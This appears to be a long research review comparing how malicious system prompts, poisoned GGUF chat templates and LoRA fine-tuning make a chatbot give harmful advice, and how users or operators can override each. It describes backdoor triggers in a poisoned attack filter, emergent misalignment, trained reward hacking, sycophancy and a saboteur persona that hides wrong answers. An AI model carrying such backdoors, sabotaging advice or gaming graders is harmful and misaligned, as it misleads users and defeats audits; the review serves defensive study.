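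Yu and colleagues similarly proved that, for long answers, a prompt much shorter than the task usually has little effect on the later part of the output. A prompt much longer than the task tends to make the model give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. An attacker who repeated the malicious instruction a huge number of times could therefore end up with a chatbot that recommends short passwords to someone asking about printers. These results concern limits, are supported by small experiments, and don't predict the length at which a particular chatbot would fail.

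A prompt may also have to overcome the model's own training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, tested this with five open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They told each model to serve one field, such as medicine, and to refuse questions about anything else. Across 21 fields, the models refused between 18% and 66% of ordinary off-topic questions, and between 1% and 45% of those written to get round the restriction. The 66% overstates how well the smallest Qwen model followed its prompt, because it also refused nearly half of the questions it should have answered.

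Dong and colleagues also told the models to play a student who struggles with mathematics. Qwen2.5-14B still solved 91% of a set of school problems, almost as many as when it played a good student. Olmo solved only 19%, so the same instruction can fail in one model and work in another. The effect of a malicious prompt that asks for wrong answers would probably vary in the same way. It should be even harder to prompt a model into doing things that developers have specifically trained it to refuse, though these tests examined the model's habit of being helpful, not its refusal of harmful requests.

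This resistance is also indirect evidence that trained behaviour is hard to bypass. If a system prompt cannot reliably suppress a model's trained helpfulness, a defensive system prompt may not suppress trained bad advice either. The comparison is loose, because developers put far more training into helpfulness than an attacker is likely to put into an adapter.

### Why obedience helps the attacker too

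Developers can train models to follow system prompts more closely. Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on realistic system prompts, first with examples of good replies and then with pairs of better and worse ones, which produced the gains in the last row of the table. The training also protected the model against instructions hidden in tool results, such as web pages or messages. On the easiest tasks in one test of such attacks, the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to zero.

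Obedience to the system prompt helps an honest operator whose attackers are outsiders. When the operator is the attacker, or an outsider has edited the operator's prompt, the same obedience works against the employee. A model that ignores an employee's attempt to change its rules will presumably also ignore an objection to three-character passwords. Mu and colleagues did not test malicious system prompts, and their training data also included refusals of harmful requests, which might offset some of the effect.

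Dong and colleagues made models follow the operator's prompt more closely without any training. Their method compares the model's scores for each possible next word under the operator's prompt and under a default prompt, and exaggerates the difference. At the strongest setting, Llama 3.1 8B refused 81% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 18%, but answered only 44% of the questions within its field, down from 99%. The method amplifies the effect of the operator's prompt whether its instructions are good or bad.

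Prompts have other advantages for an attacker who controls them. The application resends the system prompt at every turn, so an employee who talks the chatbot out of its advice corrects only that conversation, and the next employee's conversation starts with the malicious instruction intact. If the attacker notices that a certain objection works, they can add a sentence to the prompt to counter it. A prompt takes almost no effort to write, although the model has to process its tokens each time.

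### Prompts that travel with the model

Customised chatbots let a stranger control the system prompt without tampering with the company's systems. Someone who picks an assistant from the GPT Store normally sees its name and description but not its system prompt, so a creator could hide bad advice in the prompt. Hidden prompts may not stay secret, though. Mu and colleagues gathered 651 usable prompts for their training data from public collections of extracted ones.

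With an open-weight model, the chat template, which assembles the model's input, can carry the instructions instead. A benign template marks where each part of the input begins and ends, which affects how well the model can tell the operator's words from the user's. Mu and colleagues noticed that the published template for DeepSeek R1 put the system prompt before the conversation without a separate marker, and took this as a sign that the developer had not prioritized obedience to system prompts.

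A malicious template adds its own instructions to the prompt, either every time or only when the user's message contains a trigger. The template's code checks for the trigger, so the model doesn't have to learn it. The model then receives an ordinary malicious prompt, and the attack should have the same weaknesses as other malicious prompts. It can fail if the model resists the instruction or gives more weight to something else in the conversation.

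Changing a template takes little skill. GGUF, a common file format for running models on one's own machine, stores the template in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that the template is text in the file's metadata, that ordinary file-editing tools can change it, and that the software running the model loads it automatically. The attacker needs no training equipment or access to the victim's systems, but the victim must download the altered file.

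*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes how the company Pillar Security first reported such backdoors in July 2025 and later tested them across 18 models and four of the programs used to run models. The malicious text enters after the application has checked the user's message, so a filter at that point misses it. An operator who reads the system prompt won't see it either. According to the summary of a conference talk from OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation for software security, a backdoor this persistent would normally require poisoned training data or edited weights.

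The resemblance to trained behaviour depends on what the operator changes.

| Operator's action | Malicious system prompt | Malicious template | Malicious weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a new system prompt | Removed | Remains | May remain |
| Fine-tunes the model | Remains | Remains if the operator keeps the template | May remain |
| Installs a clean template | Remains | Removed | May remain |
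| Reads the text supplied with the model | Not there | Visible | Not visible |

An auditor who tests the weights with a clean template or reads only the system prompt will miss a malicious template. To catch it, the auditor has to test the complete file with its original template, or record the final text that enters the model.

A malicious template is much easier to deal with than malicious weights, though, once someone looks at it. An operator can compare it line by line with the original developer's version and replace it without retraining anything. Researchers can also search templates in bulk. *Trust at Inference Time*, by the software company Splunk, set out to do this with templates from the hundreds of thousands of publicly available GGUF files. Splunk notes that the earlier warning about poisoned templates had not demonstrated a widespread exploit. Its researchers had been alarmed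 by how little most people who run these models can see of the instructions their models receive.

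## When trained behaviour survives a change of wording or context

An attacker who trains the help chatbot to recommend three-character passwords cannot predict how employees will phrase their questions. The training examples might include "How long should a password be?" but not "Is my dog's name all right for my login?" The bad advice will carry over to new wordings only if the model learns a general tendency from the examples, not just answers to specific questions.

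A simplified calculation for one layer shows why it helps to vary the examples. Each example pushes the correction towards the attacker's answer for that example's input vector. If all the pushes are equally strong and favour the same answer, the correction's response to a new input x is proportional to

x₁ · x + x₂ · x + … + xₙ · x

where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs used in training. Let each input be the sum of two parts, one for the subject of passwords, which all the examples share, and one for the wording. Assume that every part has length 1 and that different parts are at right angles to each other. After training on 100 examples, the responses are:

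| Training examples | Response to a wording used in training | Response to a new wording |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of one question | 200 | 100 |
| 100 differently worded questions | 101 | 100 |

After training on copies of one question, a new wording gets half the response that the familiar wording gets. The figure rises to 99% after training on 100 differently worded questions about the same subject, because each wording contributes only once while the subject contributes 100 times.

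The calculation simplifies real training, in which an example that the model already answers as intended has little further effect. It also shows how a model can generalise from the wrong feature, because anything else that all the examples share, such as their system prompt, counts as much as their subject.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) tested how models learn facts by training a model on artificial sequences in which pairs of tokens appeared inside templates. When the training data had little variety, the model could become much worse at recalling the pairs in new templates. More variety improved results only with enough training, and when training was short, an intermediate amount of variety worked best. Wording can still affect models after large-scale training. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) reworded multiple-choice science questions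 and found that two 7-billion-parameter models answered fewer of them correctly.

Further training can also help models apply memorised answers to new wordings of a question. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised facts with a key token in place of a normal question. Researchers then trained them on one ordinary question form for some of the facts, and the models could answer differently worded questions about the others. A bad answer tied to one phrase might similarly spread to new wordings after a little more training, though these experiments involved facts rather than advice.

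### The same behaviour under 15 system prompts

Zhao and colleagues measured persistence across contexts by training the same behaviours under different system prompts. They used two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four behaviours and 15 prompts, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each combination, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The study did not include full fine-tuning. The four behaviours were:

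- mentioning goblins, whatever the user asked about
- keeping the reasoning short on mathematics problems
- sycophancy, meaning that the model confirms a user's wrong answer
- reward hacking, here writing code that passes the tests the model can see but fails hidden ones.

The sycophancy training is an example of trained behaviour carrying over to a new situation. The users in the training examples were always right, and the model learned to praise them. When the users were wrong at test time, the models in one set of runs still confirmed the wrong answer 67% of the time under the training prompt and 46% under other prompts.

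Narrowness, the gap between a model's score under its training prompt and its average score under other prompts, varied widely. Qwen3-4B, trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 percentage points. When the goblin training used a prompt describing a playful, nerdy mentor instead, narrowness was 61.9 points. Reward hacking trained under "You are a helpful assistant" was about as common under other prompts (69.5%) as under the training prompt (69.0%).

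Zhao and colleagues explain the difference in terms of a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model portrays when nobody gives it a character. They propose that this persona influences the model's replies in every context. Training that alters the persona therefore affects the model's behaviour in every context, while training under an unusual prompt may alter only what the model does under that prompt.

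To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default before any fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 pieces of web text through the model under each prompt and averaged the vectors at the last input token, which gave one vector μ(s) per layer for each prompt s. The distance from the default is

d(s) = average over the middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(s), μ(s₀))]

where s₀ is the input with no added system prompt. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a prompt that leaves the model in its default state has a distance of zero.

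Behaviour trained under prompts more distant from the default persona was narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The abstract mistakenly attributes narrowness to similarity with the default persona. These correlations leave roughly half of the variation in narrowness unexplained in Qwen and two thirds in Llama. The strength of the relationship also differed between behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank prompts, not to forecast how far a behaviour will spread.

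Changing the distance changed how widely the behaviour spread, which is better evidence that distance is a cause. The researchers first trained a model to reply to ordinary web text under a chosen prompt as it would with no system prompt, then trained one of the behaviours under the chosen prompt. The behaviour spread more widely in all nine combinations they tried, and in one the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Earlier training on a different behaviour can have the same effect. After a model had learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, sycophancy trained under other prompts had an average narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7.

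The team also used activation patching to look for the part of the input on which each behaviour depended. While the fine-tuned model processed an input, they replaced its vectors at certain tokens in one layer with those of the original model. If the behaviour became rarer, it depended on those vectors. For narrow behaviours, patching the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn had the largest effects. For broad behaviours, the largest effects came from patching the marker that opens the assistant's reply, which is the same in every conversation. In a model trained to reward-hack as a "helpful assistant", patching the assistant marker in a single layer cut the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

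The narrow behaviours resemble the animal preference that Nief and colleagues traced to the word "Qwen". A new system prompt may remove a narrow behaviour but leave a broad one almost unchanged, and the operator doesn't know which kind a suspect model has.

Trained behaviour may persist even under a prompt that forbids it. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on coding problems with a loophole in the grading, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it examples. The trained model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt telling it to solve the problems normally. All these results concern fixed system prompts. The study did not test whether trained behaviour persists when the context builds up over a long conversation or comes from a document.

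### What a backdoor takes as its trigger

A trigger can also generalise, and the attacker may not know in advance which part of it the model will learn. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a single-author preprint, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to classify users' messages as harmless or as attempts to hijack an application. A company might install such an adapter as a security filter. The adapter outputs only a one-word verdict, so its task is much simpler than giving advice.

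Lelle trained Qwen2.5-1.5B as a filter for attacks, and added 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones to teach it to classify an attack as harmless when it included a certain phrase. The poisoned examples made up 4.4% of the enlarged set, though the preprint gives 4.2%. With a rank-16 adapter, the filter let through all 60 test attacks that included the phrase. It still classified 95.7% of ordinary test messages correctly, the same share as a filter trained without the poisoned examples, so a standard accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

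The trigger phrase followed a recognisable pattern and contained one distinctive token. Lelle expected the model to learn the pattern and tested this with dozens of other phrases. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Phrase added to the attack | 25 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger itself | 100% | 100% |
| New phrases with the same token and pattern | 92% | 96% |
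| The same token without the full pattern | 81% | 90% |
| The same pattern with another term in place of the token | 20% | 17% |
| Such other terms without the pattern | 16% | 18% |
| Rare, meaningless phrases | 3% | 3% |

The model had learned to respond to the token, and keeping the pattern made almost no difference once the token was gone. The other terms had a small effect compared with meaningless phrases, perhaps because they belonged to the same field as the token.

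This generalisation developed as the number of poisoned examples grew. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked on 53% of attacks, while new phrases with the same token and pattern worked on only 26%. Lelle tentatively suggests that the model nearly memorises the phrase at first and later relies on the simpler feature. Each figure comes from a single adapter, and results in this range varied considerably between training runs.

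Llama 3.2 1B learned a different trigger than Qwen did from the same data. Across three runs with 25 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 70.6%, though one run reached no more than 30%. In the two stronger runs, the model responded to a common token at the beginning of the phrase. Attacks succeeded 84–90% of the time with phrases that began with the same letters, compared with 6–10% for all others. Even a meaningless phrase worked if it began that way. Writing the original trigger in capitals, which had made no difference to Qwen, cut its success rate to 5–8%.

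In Qwen, a second trigger, made of ordinary words, worked on 79% of attacks on average. The model responded to a combination of several words rather than a single token. A tester who knew the poisoned phrase would still not know which other inputs might set off the backdoor.

The attack's success also depended on the adapter's rank. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary messages stayed between 95% and 97%. The rank-16 figure seems to rest on one run, but three runs each with 23 and 24 poisoned examples averaged 92% and 94%. The rank-8 result agrees with Liang and colleagues' finding that low ranks resist backdoors better when only a few examples are poisoned. This protection is limited, since the attack still succeeded about half the time, and a larger Qwen model needed even fewer poisoned examples.

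Lelle's training set included hundreds of correctly labelled messages without the trigger, which probably helped to confine the bad behaviour to messages with it. Zhao and colleagues tested training sets in which every example contains the trigger. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, using one of four triggers as the system prompt, and then asked it general questions about other subjects. With the trigger, 57–67% of the answers were misaligned. Under other system prompts, 28–49% were still misaligned, enough for an ordinary test to detect the problem. But a modified training method reduced the rate under other prompts to 2–5%, so testers can't rely on a backdoored model to misbehave noticeably without its trigger.

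### When bad advice spreads to other subjects

The questions in that test had nothing to do with finance, so the models had generalised across subjects as well as prompts. This is called emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Reported rates vary widely. Drake and Eberstadt report that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

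The choice of questions explains some of the variation. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% came from eight questions the original team selected after the fact for bringing out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Training on bad advice tends to cause more misalignment than training on insecure code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers generated 6,000 varied questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers. Every field produced broad misalignment to a similar degree, and more than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the difference from code came from how they had generated the advice rather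 than from its subject.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice respectively, on 168 questions about other subjects, asking each question eight times. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model. A help chatbot trained on bad password advice might likewise give harmful answers about medicine, but none of these experiments used password advice.

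Some of the damage can come from fine-tuning itself. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They asked each version the eight original questions 30 times and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better alignment.

| Model | Before training | Secure code | Insecure code |
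|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The Qwen models, trained with LoRA, lost points after training on secure code as well as insecure code. Qwen3-235B lost about a third as many points from secure code as from insecure code. The GPT models, trained with full fine-tuning, lost none from secure code, but the two groups differ in so many other ways that LoRA may not be the reason for this difference.

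Costa and Vicente also had the models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. All four models became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character, though secure-code training caused much of this inconsistency too. The researchers suggest that harmful training damages a model's ability to portray any character, besides making its usual assistant character worse. If so, an operator who gives such a model a carefully written role in the system prompt might get less stable behaviour than expected.

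Many open-weight models show little or no emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA to train 12 of them on secure code and on insecure code, twice each, and compared how they completed 240 neutral sentences. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in only one run. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both have more than 200 billion parameters, and misalignment increased with model size overall.

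Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They trained 104 LoRA adapters, one for each combination of eight open-weight models and 13 harmful datasets. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the training subject. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r' the rate afterwards, their measure is

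shift = (r' − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a shift of 0.5, because the increase is half the gap between 20% and 100%. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Differences in model size, training data and questions partly explain why the two studies appear to disagree. Domingues and colleagues tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen an effect that begins at 200 billion. They also used many kinds of bad advice and questions designed to bring out specific behaviours. Insecure code, the only material in Schreiber and Goldstein's main comparison, produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions in any of their models, but it produced an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Both studies have weaknesses. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage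 points on tests of general ability, which may explain some of its high score, and each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

Misalignment also spreads unevenly within a single model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activations before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would get worse answers. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of adapters with identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions. In 68% of the pairs, the adapters differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of bad behaviour, most often deception. An overall misalignment rate is therefore weak evidence of which bad behaviours a user will meet.

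### Strength on one subject and spread to others

A model can thoroughly learn the harmful task it is trained on without becoming harmful elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and tested both their insecure coding and their answers on other subjects. In the seven runs where misalignment spread, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code skill before the spread became detectable. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned all of it by then. The models that never showed any spread are also examples if they learned the coding task equally well.

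The separation was less clean when the training material was closer to the test questions. When models were trained on medical material, stopping early prevented a general rise in untruthful answers in only 67% of cases. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and behaved better on other subjects. Whether a harmful skill stays confined seems to depend on the skill, the model and the length of training.

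Misalignment that spreads widely doesn't show that the trained behaviour is strong. In Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of LoRA ranks, the adapter whose misalignment spread furthest was not the one that learned to write insecure code best.

Someone testing the help chatbot therefore needs to ask about passwords as well as other subjects. The chatbot could give sound answers about medicine and money but still give harmful advice about passwords. If it gave harmful answers about medicine, the tester could not tell from them that the attacker had trained it on passwords.

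## Prompts and fine-tuning tested side by side

Few experiments put a malicious prompt and malicious training through the same test. Coalson and colleagues ran one and found that five examples of direct answers largely stopped a prompted model from asking endless questions but barely affected a trained one. A few other studies also compare prompts with training or with other changes inside the model. Some measure how strongly a behaviour appears when nobody tries to counter it, and others measure how well it persists when somebody does. A method that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

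### Telling a model to drop its persona

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, giving 11 personas to each of three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Most personas were harmless, such as a sarcastic assistant and a poetic one, but the set also included a saboteur that hides malice in apparently helpful advice, much like the password adviser.

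The researchers described each persona in about ten first-person statements and used them in three ways:

- **Prompting.** They put the statements in the system prompt.
- **Steering.** They added a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors while it was running, without changing the weights. To find this vector, they compared the model's internal vectors with and without the persona prompt.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained LoRA adapters of rank 64. A larger model played the persona from a prompt, and the small model learned to answer in the same way without one. In a second stage, called introspection, the small model trained on its own writing about its character and on conversations with a copy of itself.

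They then collected replies to 500 user messages. They repeated this eight times, each time adding to every message a different instruction to drop the persona. One instruction told the model to ignore any role-play, and another asked it to reply in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

A separate, smaller language model, trained on replies to the plain messages, classified which of the 11 personas had written each text. A persona counted as having survived if the classifier could still identify it after the added instruction. Performance was measured with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the classifier finds most of a persona's replies and rarely confuses them with those of other personas. Random guessing among 11 equally common personas would score about 0.09.

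The models dropped prompted personas most easily, often going back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering kept the persona in place much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma, but it did poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuning did best on average across the three models, and it did better with the introspection stage than without it.

This supports the claim that trained behaviour is harder to bypass, but the instructions meant different things for different models. Five of the eight instructions told the model to answer naturally, normally or as its real self, without defining those terms. A prompted model's normal way of answering is how it answered before the prompt, whereas the persona may have become normal for a trained model, so one that stays sarcastic could be following the instruction. Maiya and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to know whether training had changed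 the model's default character or only taught it a role.

The distinction makes only some practical difference to the employee with the password question. "Just answer normally" might stop the malicious behaviour in a prompted chatbot and have no effect on a trained one, whatever the reason. But the employee could also ask for something specific, such as advice that meets NIST's rules. Of the eight instructions tested, the request for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant comes closest to that, but the reported averages combine it with the other seven, so they don't show its separate effect.

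The classifier also measures persona rather than harm. It must assign every reply to one of the 11 personas, even if none fits, and it doesn't check whether the advice is sound. A saboteur told to be neutral could drop its characteristic phrasing and still recommend three characters, which would count as a broken persona. It could also keep the phrasing and give good advice. Since the results are averages over all 11 personas, only one of which was a saboteur, they provide little evidence about malicious advice in particular.

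### Good answers earlier in the conversation

A second test measured whether a trained persona still appears in a conversation that began without it. The unmodified model answered the user's first message. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a fine-tuned model wrote the second reply. Its context contained the first model's ordinary, helpful answer, presented as its own. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second reply.

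| F1 score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Imitation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After one ordinary answer, some of the less thoroughly trained models' replies fell out of character, most often in Qwen. Introspection training closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score in all three models. It also added more training, so the gain may come partly from the amount of text rather than the kind.

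The test had no prompted version, so it cannot show that training beats prompting here. It does show that two LoRA adapters for the same persona can differ considerably in how easily context overrides them, so a hurried attacker may end up with a less resistant one.

Maiya and colleagues also had a language model judge which of two replies was more coherent, given the persona. The fully trained models beat the prompted ones in 89.2% of comparisons for Llama and 93.4% for Qwen, but only 56.5% for Gemma. Prompted models tended to overact, which might make a prompted saboteur easier to notice. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also played the personas for the small models to imitate, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. The researchers acknowledge that model judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend checking the results with human raters.

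### What the saboteur did to test scores

The clearest sign of harm comes from standard tests that the researchers ran to check whether character training damages a model's general abilities. Training on two benevolent personas changed most scores only slightly, but the model trained as a saboteur became less accurate on factual questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, ARC Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

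| Model | TruthfulQA | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 → 34.1 | 59.2 → 41.9 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 → 35.6 | 59.0 → 52.7 | 74.1 → 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 → 35.8 | 59.0 → 49.3 | 60.6 → 56.8 |

Qwen's MMLU score hardly changed, and Gemma's fell by little more than the margin of error. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by 19 points, but malice can't account for the whole drop, because Qwen also lost about seven points with each of the benevolent personas.

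Maiya and colleagues suggest that the saboteur's losses may be intentional, because its training examples included subtly wrong answers. If so, the lower scores roughly measure the bad advice itself, and they are also evidence about whether users can bypass the sabotage through prompting. The standard procedure places five solved examples before each MMLU question and 25 before each ARC question. Llama still lost 17 points on ARC, so the 25 solved examples did not restore its accuracy. The experiment does not show whether the model still had the right answers and withheld them or whether training had damaged its knowledge. A user might be able to recover the answers through prompting only if the model still had them.

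The losses can also make an attack easier to detect. An operator who compared a downloaded model with its base on MMLU, a public benchmark, could notice a 13-point fall, but would have missed the saboteur in Qwen if they had used only MMLU.

### A safety prompt against trained compliance

Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on harmful requests, using only Qwen3-4B, to motivate their study of how behaviour spreads across system prompts. They fine-tuned the model, without a system prompt, to accept requests it would normally refuse. They then tested the original and fine-tuned models with no system prompt, with a "safety" prompt containing instructions to refuse harmful requests, and with a "malicious" prompt containing instructions to accept everything. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model accepted.

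| System prompt | Original model | Model trained to accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Safety | 0% | 26.2% |
| Malicious | 76.1% | 100% |

Training was a stronger attack than prompting. The original model accepted about three quarters of the harmful requests when given the malicious prompt, while the trained model accepted all of them without it.

Even so, the safety prompt reversed most of the training's effect, cutting acceptance of harmful requests from 100% to 26.2% without changing the weights. An operator who installed this model with such a prompt would be much safer than one who installed it without, but the model would still accept about one harmful request in four.

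The original model still behaved safely under the malicious prompt in 23.9% of cases, and the maliciously trained model still behaved maliciously under the safety prompt in 26.2%. The similarity of these rates is weak evidence because it comes from one small model. But the results don't suggest that malicious training is much harder to override with a prompt than the developer's safety training.

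Under both prompts, the model had to answer with one word, "accept" or "refuse", so these tests measured only its stated decision. A model that answers "accept" may still refuse or give a useless answer when it responds to the request itself. The format could also have made the safety prompt more effective, because the model had to classify the request before doing anything else, whereas in an ordinary conversation it would start answering straight away.

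Zhao and colleagues also did not test what happens when the user argues against the malicious system prompt while it is still in place, or argues with the trained model. That comparison would matter most to the employee. Replacing the malicious prompt with the safety prompt returns the original model to 0%, but this removes the malicious prompt rather than bypassing it.

*Point of Order* (2025) describes models that imitate individual speakers at civic meetings. When the researchers removed the description of the speaker or the whole system prompt, models without fine-tuning often produced generic summaries instead. Fine-tuned models depended on the prompt much less. This confirms that trained behaviour doesn't need its instructions to be present, but the behaviour was harmless imitation, and nobody tried to get the models to stop by prompting them.

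Other defensive prompts have done much worse than the one in the acceptance test. Coalson and colleagues' defensive prompt did not shorten the conversations, and the model that Zhao and colleagues trained through reinforcement learning exploited its grader just as often when told not to. The safety prompt in the acceptance test may have worked better because the original model had been thoroughly trained to refuse harmful requests, so the prompt only had to restore those refusals. It also named the behaviour that had gone wrong. An operator who doesn't know that a chatbot gives bad advice about passwords is unlikely to write a prompt about them, and "do not give harmful advice" may be too vague to help.

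### Strong at first, weak when challenged

Initially, training does not always produce stronger behaviour than prompting. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making four models from Google's Gemma family work a given concept into their answers, such as terms related to apple trees. For each concept, they wrote a system prompt and trained a small rank-4 LoRA adapter, among other methods. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 2 for how well they included the concept, followed the user's request and read as fluent text. The three scores were combined so that a low mark on any one sharply reduced the overall score.

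| Gemma model | System prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.70–0.73 | 0.79–0.80 |
| 9 billion | 1.07–1.08 | 0.63 |
| 12 billion | 1.49 | 0.95 |
| 27 billion | 1.55 | 0.98 |

LoRA did slightly better than the prompt in the smallest model, but the prompt did much better in the other three. The adapters were small and were trained on few examples, and Wu and colleagues note that a more exhaustive search of training settings might have improved them. Still, a prompt of a sentence or two can have a large effect on a larger model that follows instructions well. If the model can produce a behaviour and doesn't refuse to, an attacker with access to the system prompt may get a stronger effect from a written instruction than from a modest training run.

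The ranking changed when users opposed the system prompt. Another part of the study compared a system prompt that told the model to avoid something with a steering vector that pushed the model's internal vectors away from it. In the first round, users' messages only invited the unwanted content. In the second, which used 20 rules such as restrictions on format, users told the model outright not to follow its system prompt. Scores again range from 0 to 2, and higher scores mean better suppression.

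| Gemma model | Prompt, users invite it | Vector, users invite it | Prompt, users attack the prompt | Vector, users attack the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 27 billion | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The prompt was better at suppression than the vector until users attacked it, and then it was clearly worse. The two rounds used different content, so the size of each method's fall is uncertain, but the comparison within each round is fair. The attack also worked better on larger models, which Wu and colleagues attribute to those models being better at following instructions, including instructions to disregard earlier ones. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message made the results worse in this test, but the repeated prompt held up about as well as the vector when users supplied a long series of examples that broke the rules.

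The first round of tests alone would suggest that prompting is the more reliable method. However, the results support the claim about LoRA only indirectly, because the researchers did not run the suppression tests on their LoRA adapters. An adapter might resist suppression as well as the vector did, but its effect depends on the input, so a user's message could still weaken it.

All of the suppressed behaviour was harmless, and the prompts in this part restricted the model rather than telling it to deceive. A malicious operator's prompt telling the chatbot to recommend short passwords might be easier or harder for an employee to override by saying "ignore your instructions". The employee would also need to suspect something first.

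### A comparison of 50 behaviours without the trained models

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) covered far more kinds of behaviour. The 50 it tested included deception, manipulation and sycophancy, as well as personality traits, unusual punctuation and impersonations of pirates and Marie Curie. The methods section describes a comparison of prompting, steering and fine-tuning, but the results cover only prompting and steering. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether LoRA training is stronger than a prompt.

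The comparison shows how much a very simple prompt can achieve. Each prompt consisted of "You are", a description of the persona and a question. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how clearly it showed the intended behaviour. The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of behaviour | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 69.4 | 71.3 |
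| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Of the four types of behaviour, misaligned behaviour scored lowest under prompting. Safety training may have held the model back, as it partly did when Zhao and colleagues used their malicious prompt. But each behaviour had its own scoring instructions, so a 69 for deception and an 88 for extraversion may not be comparable.

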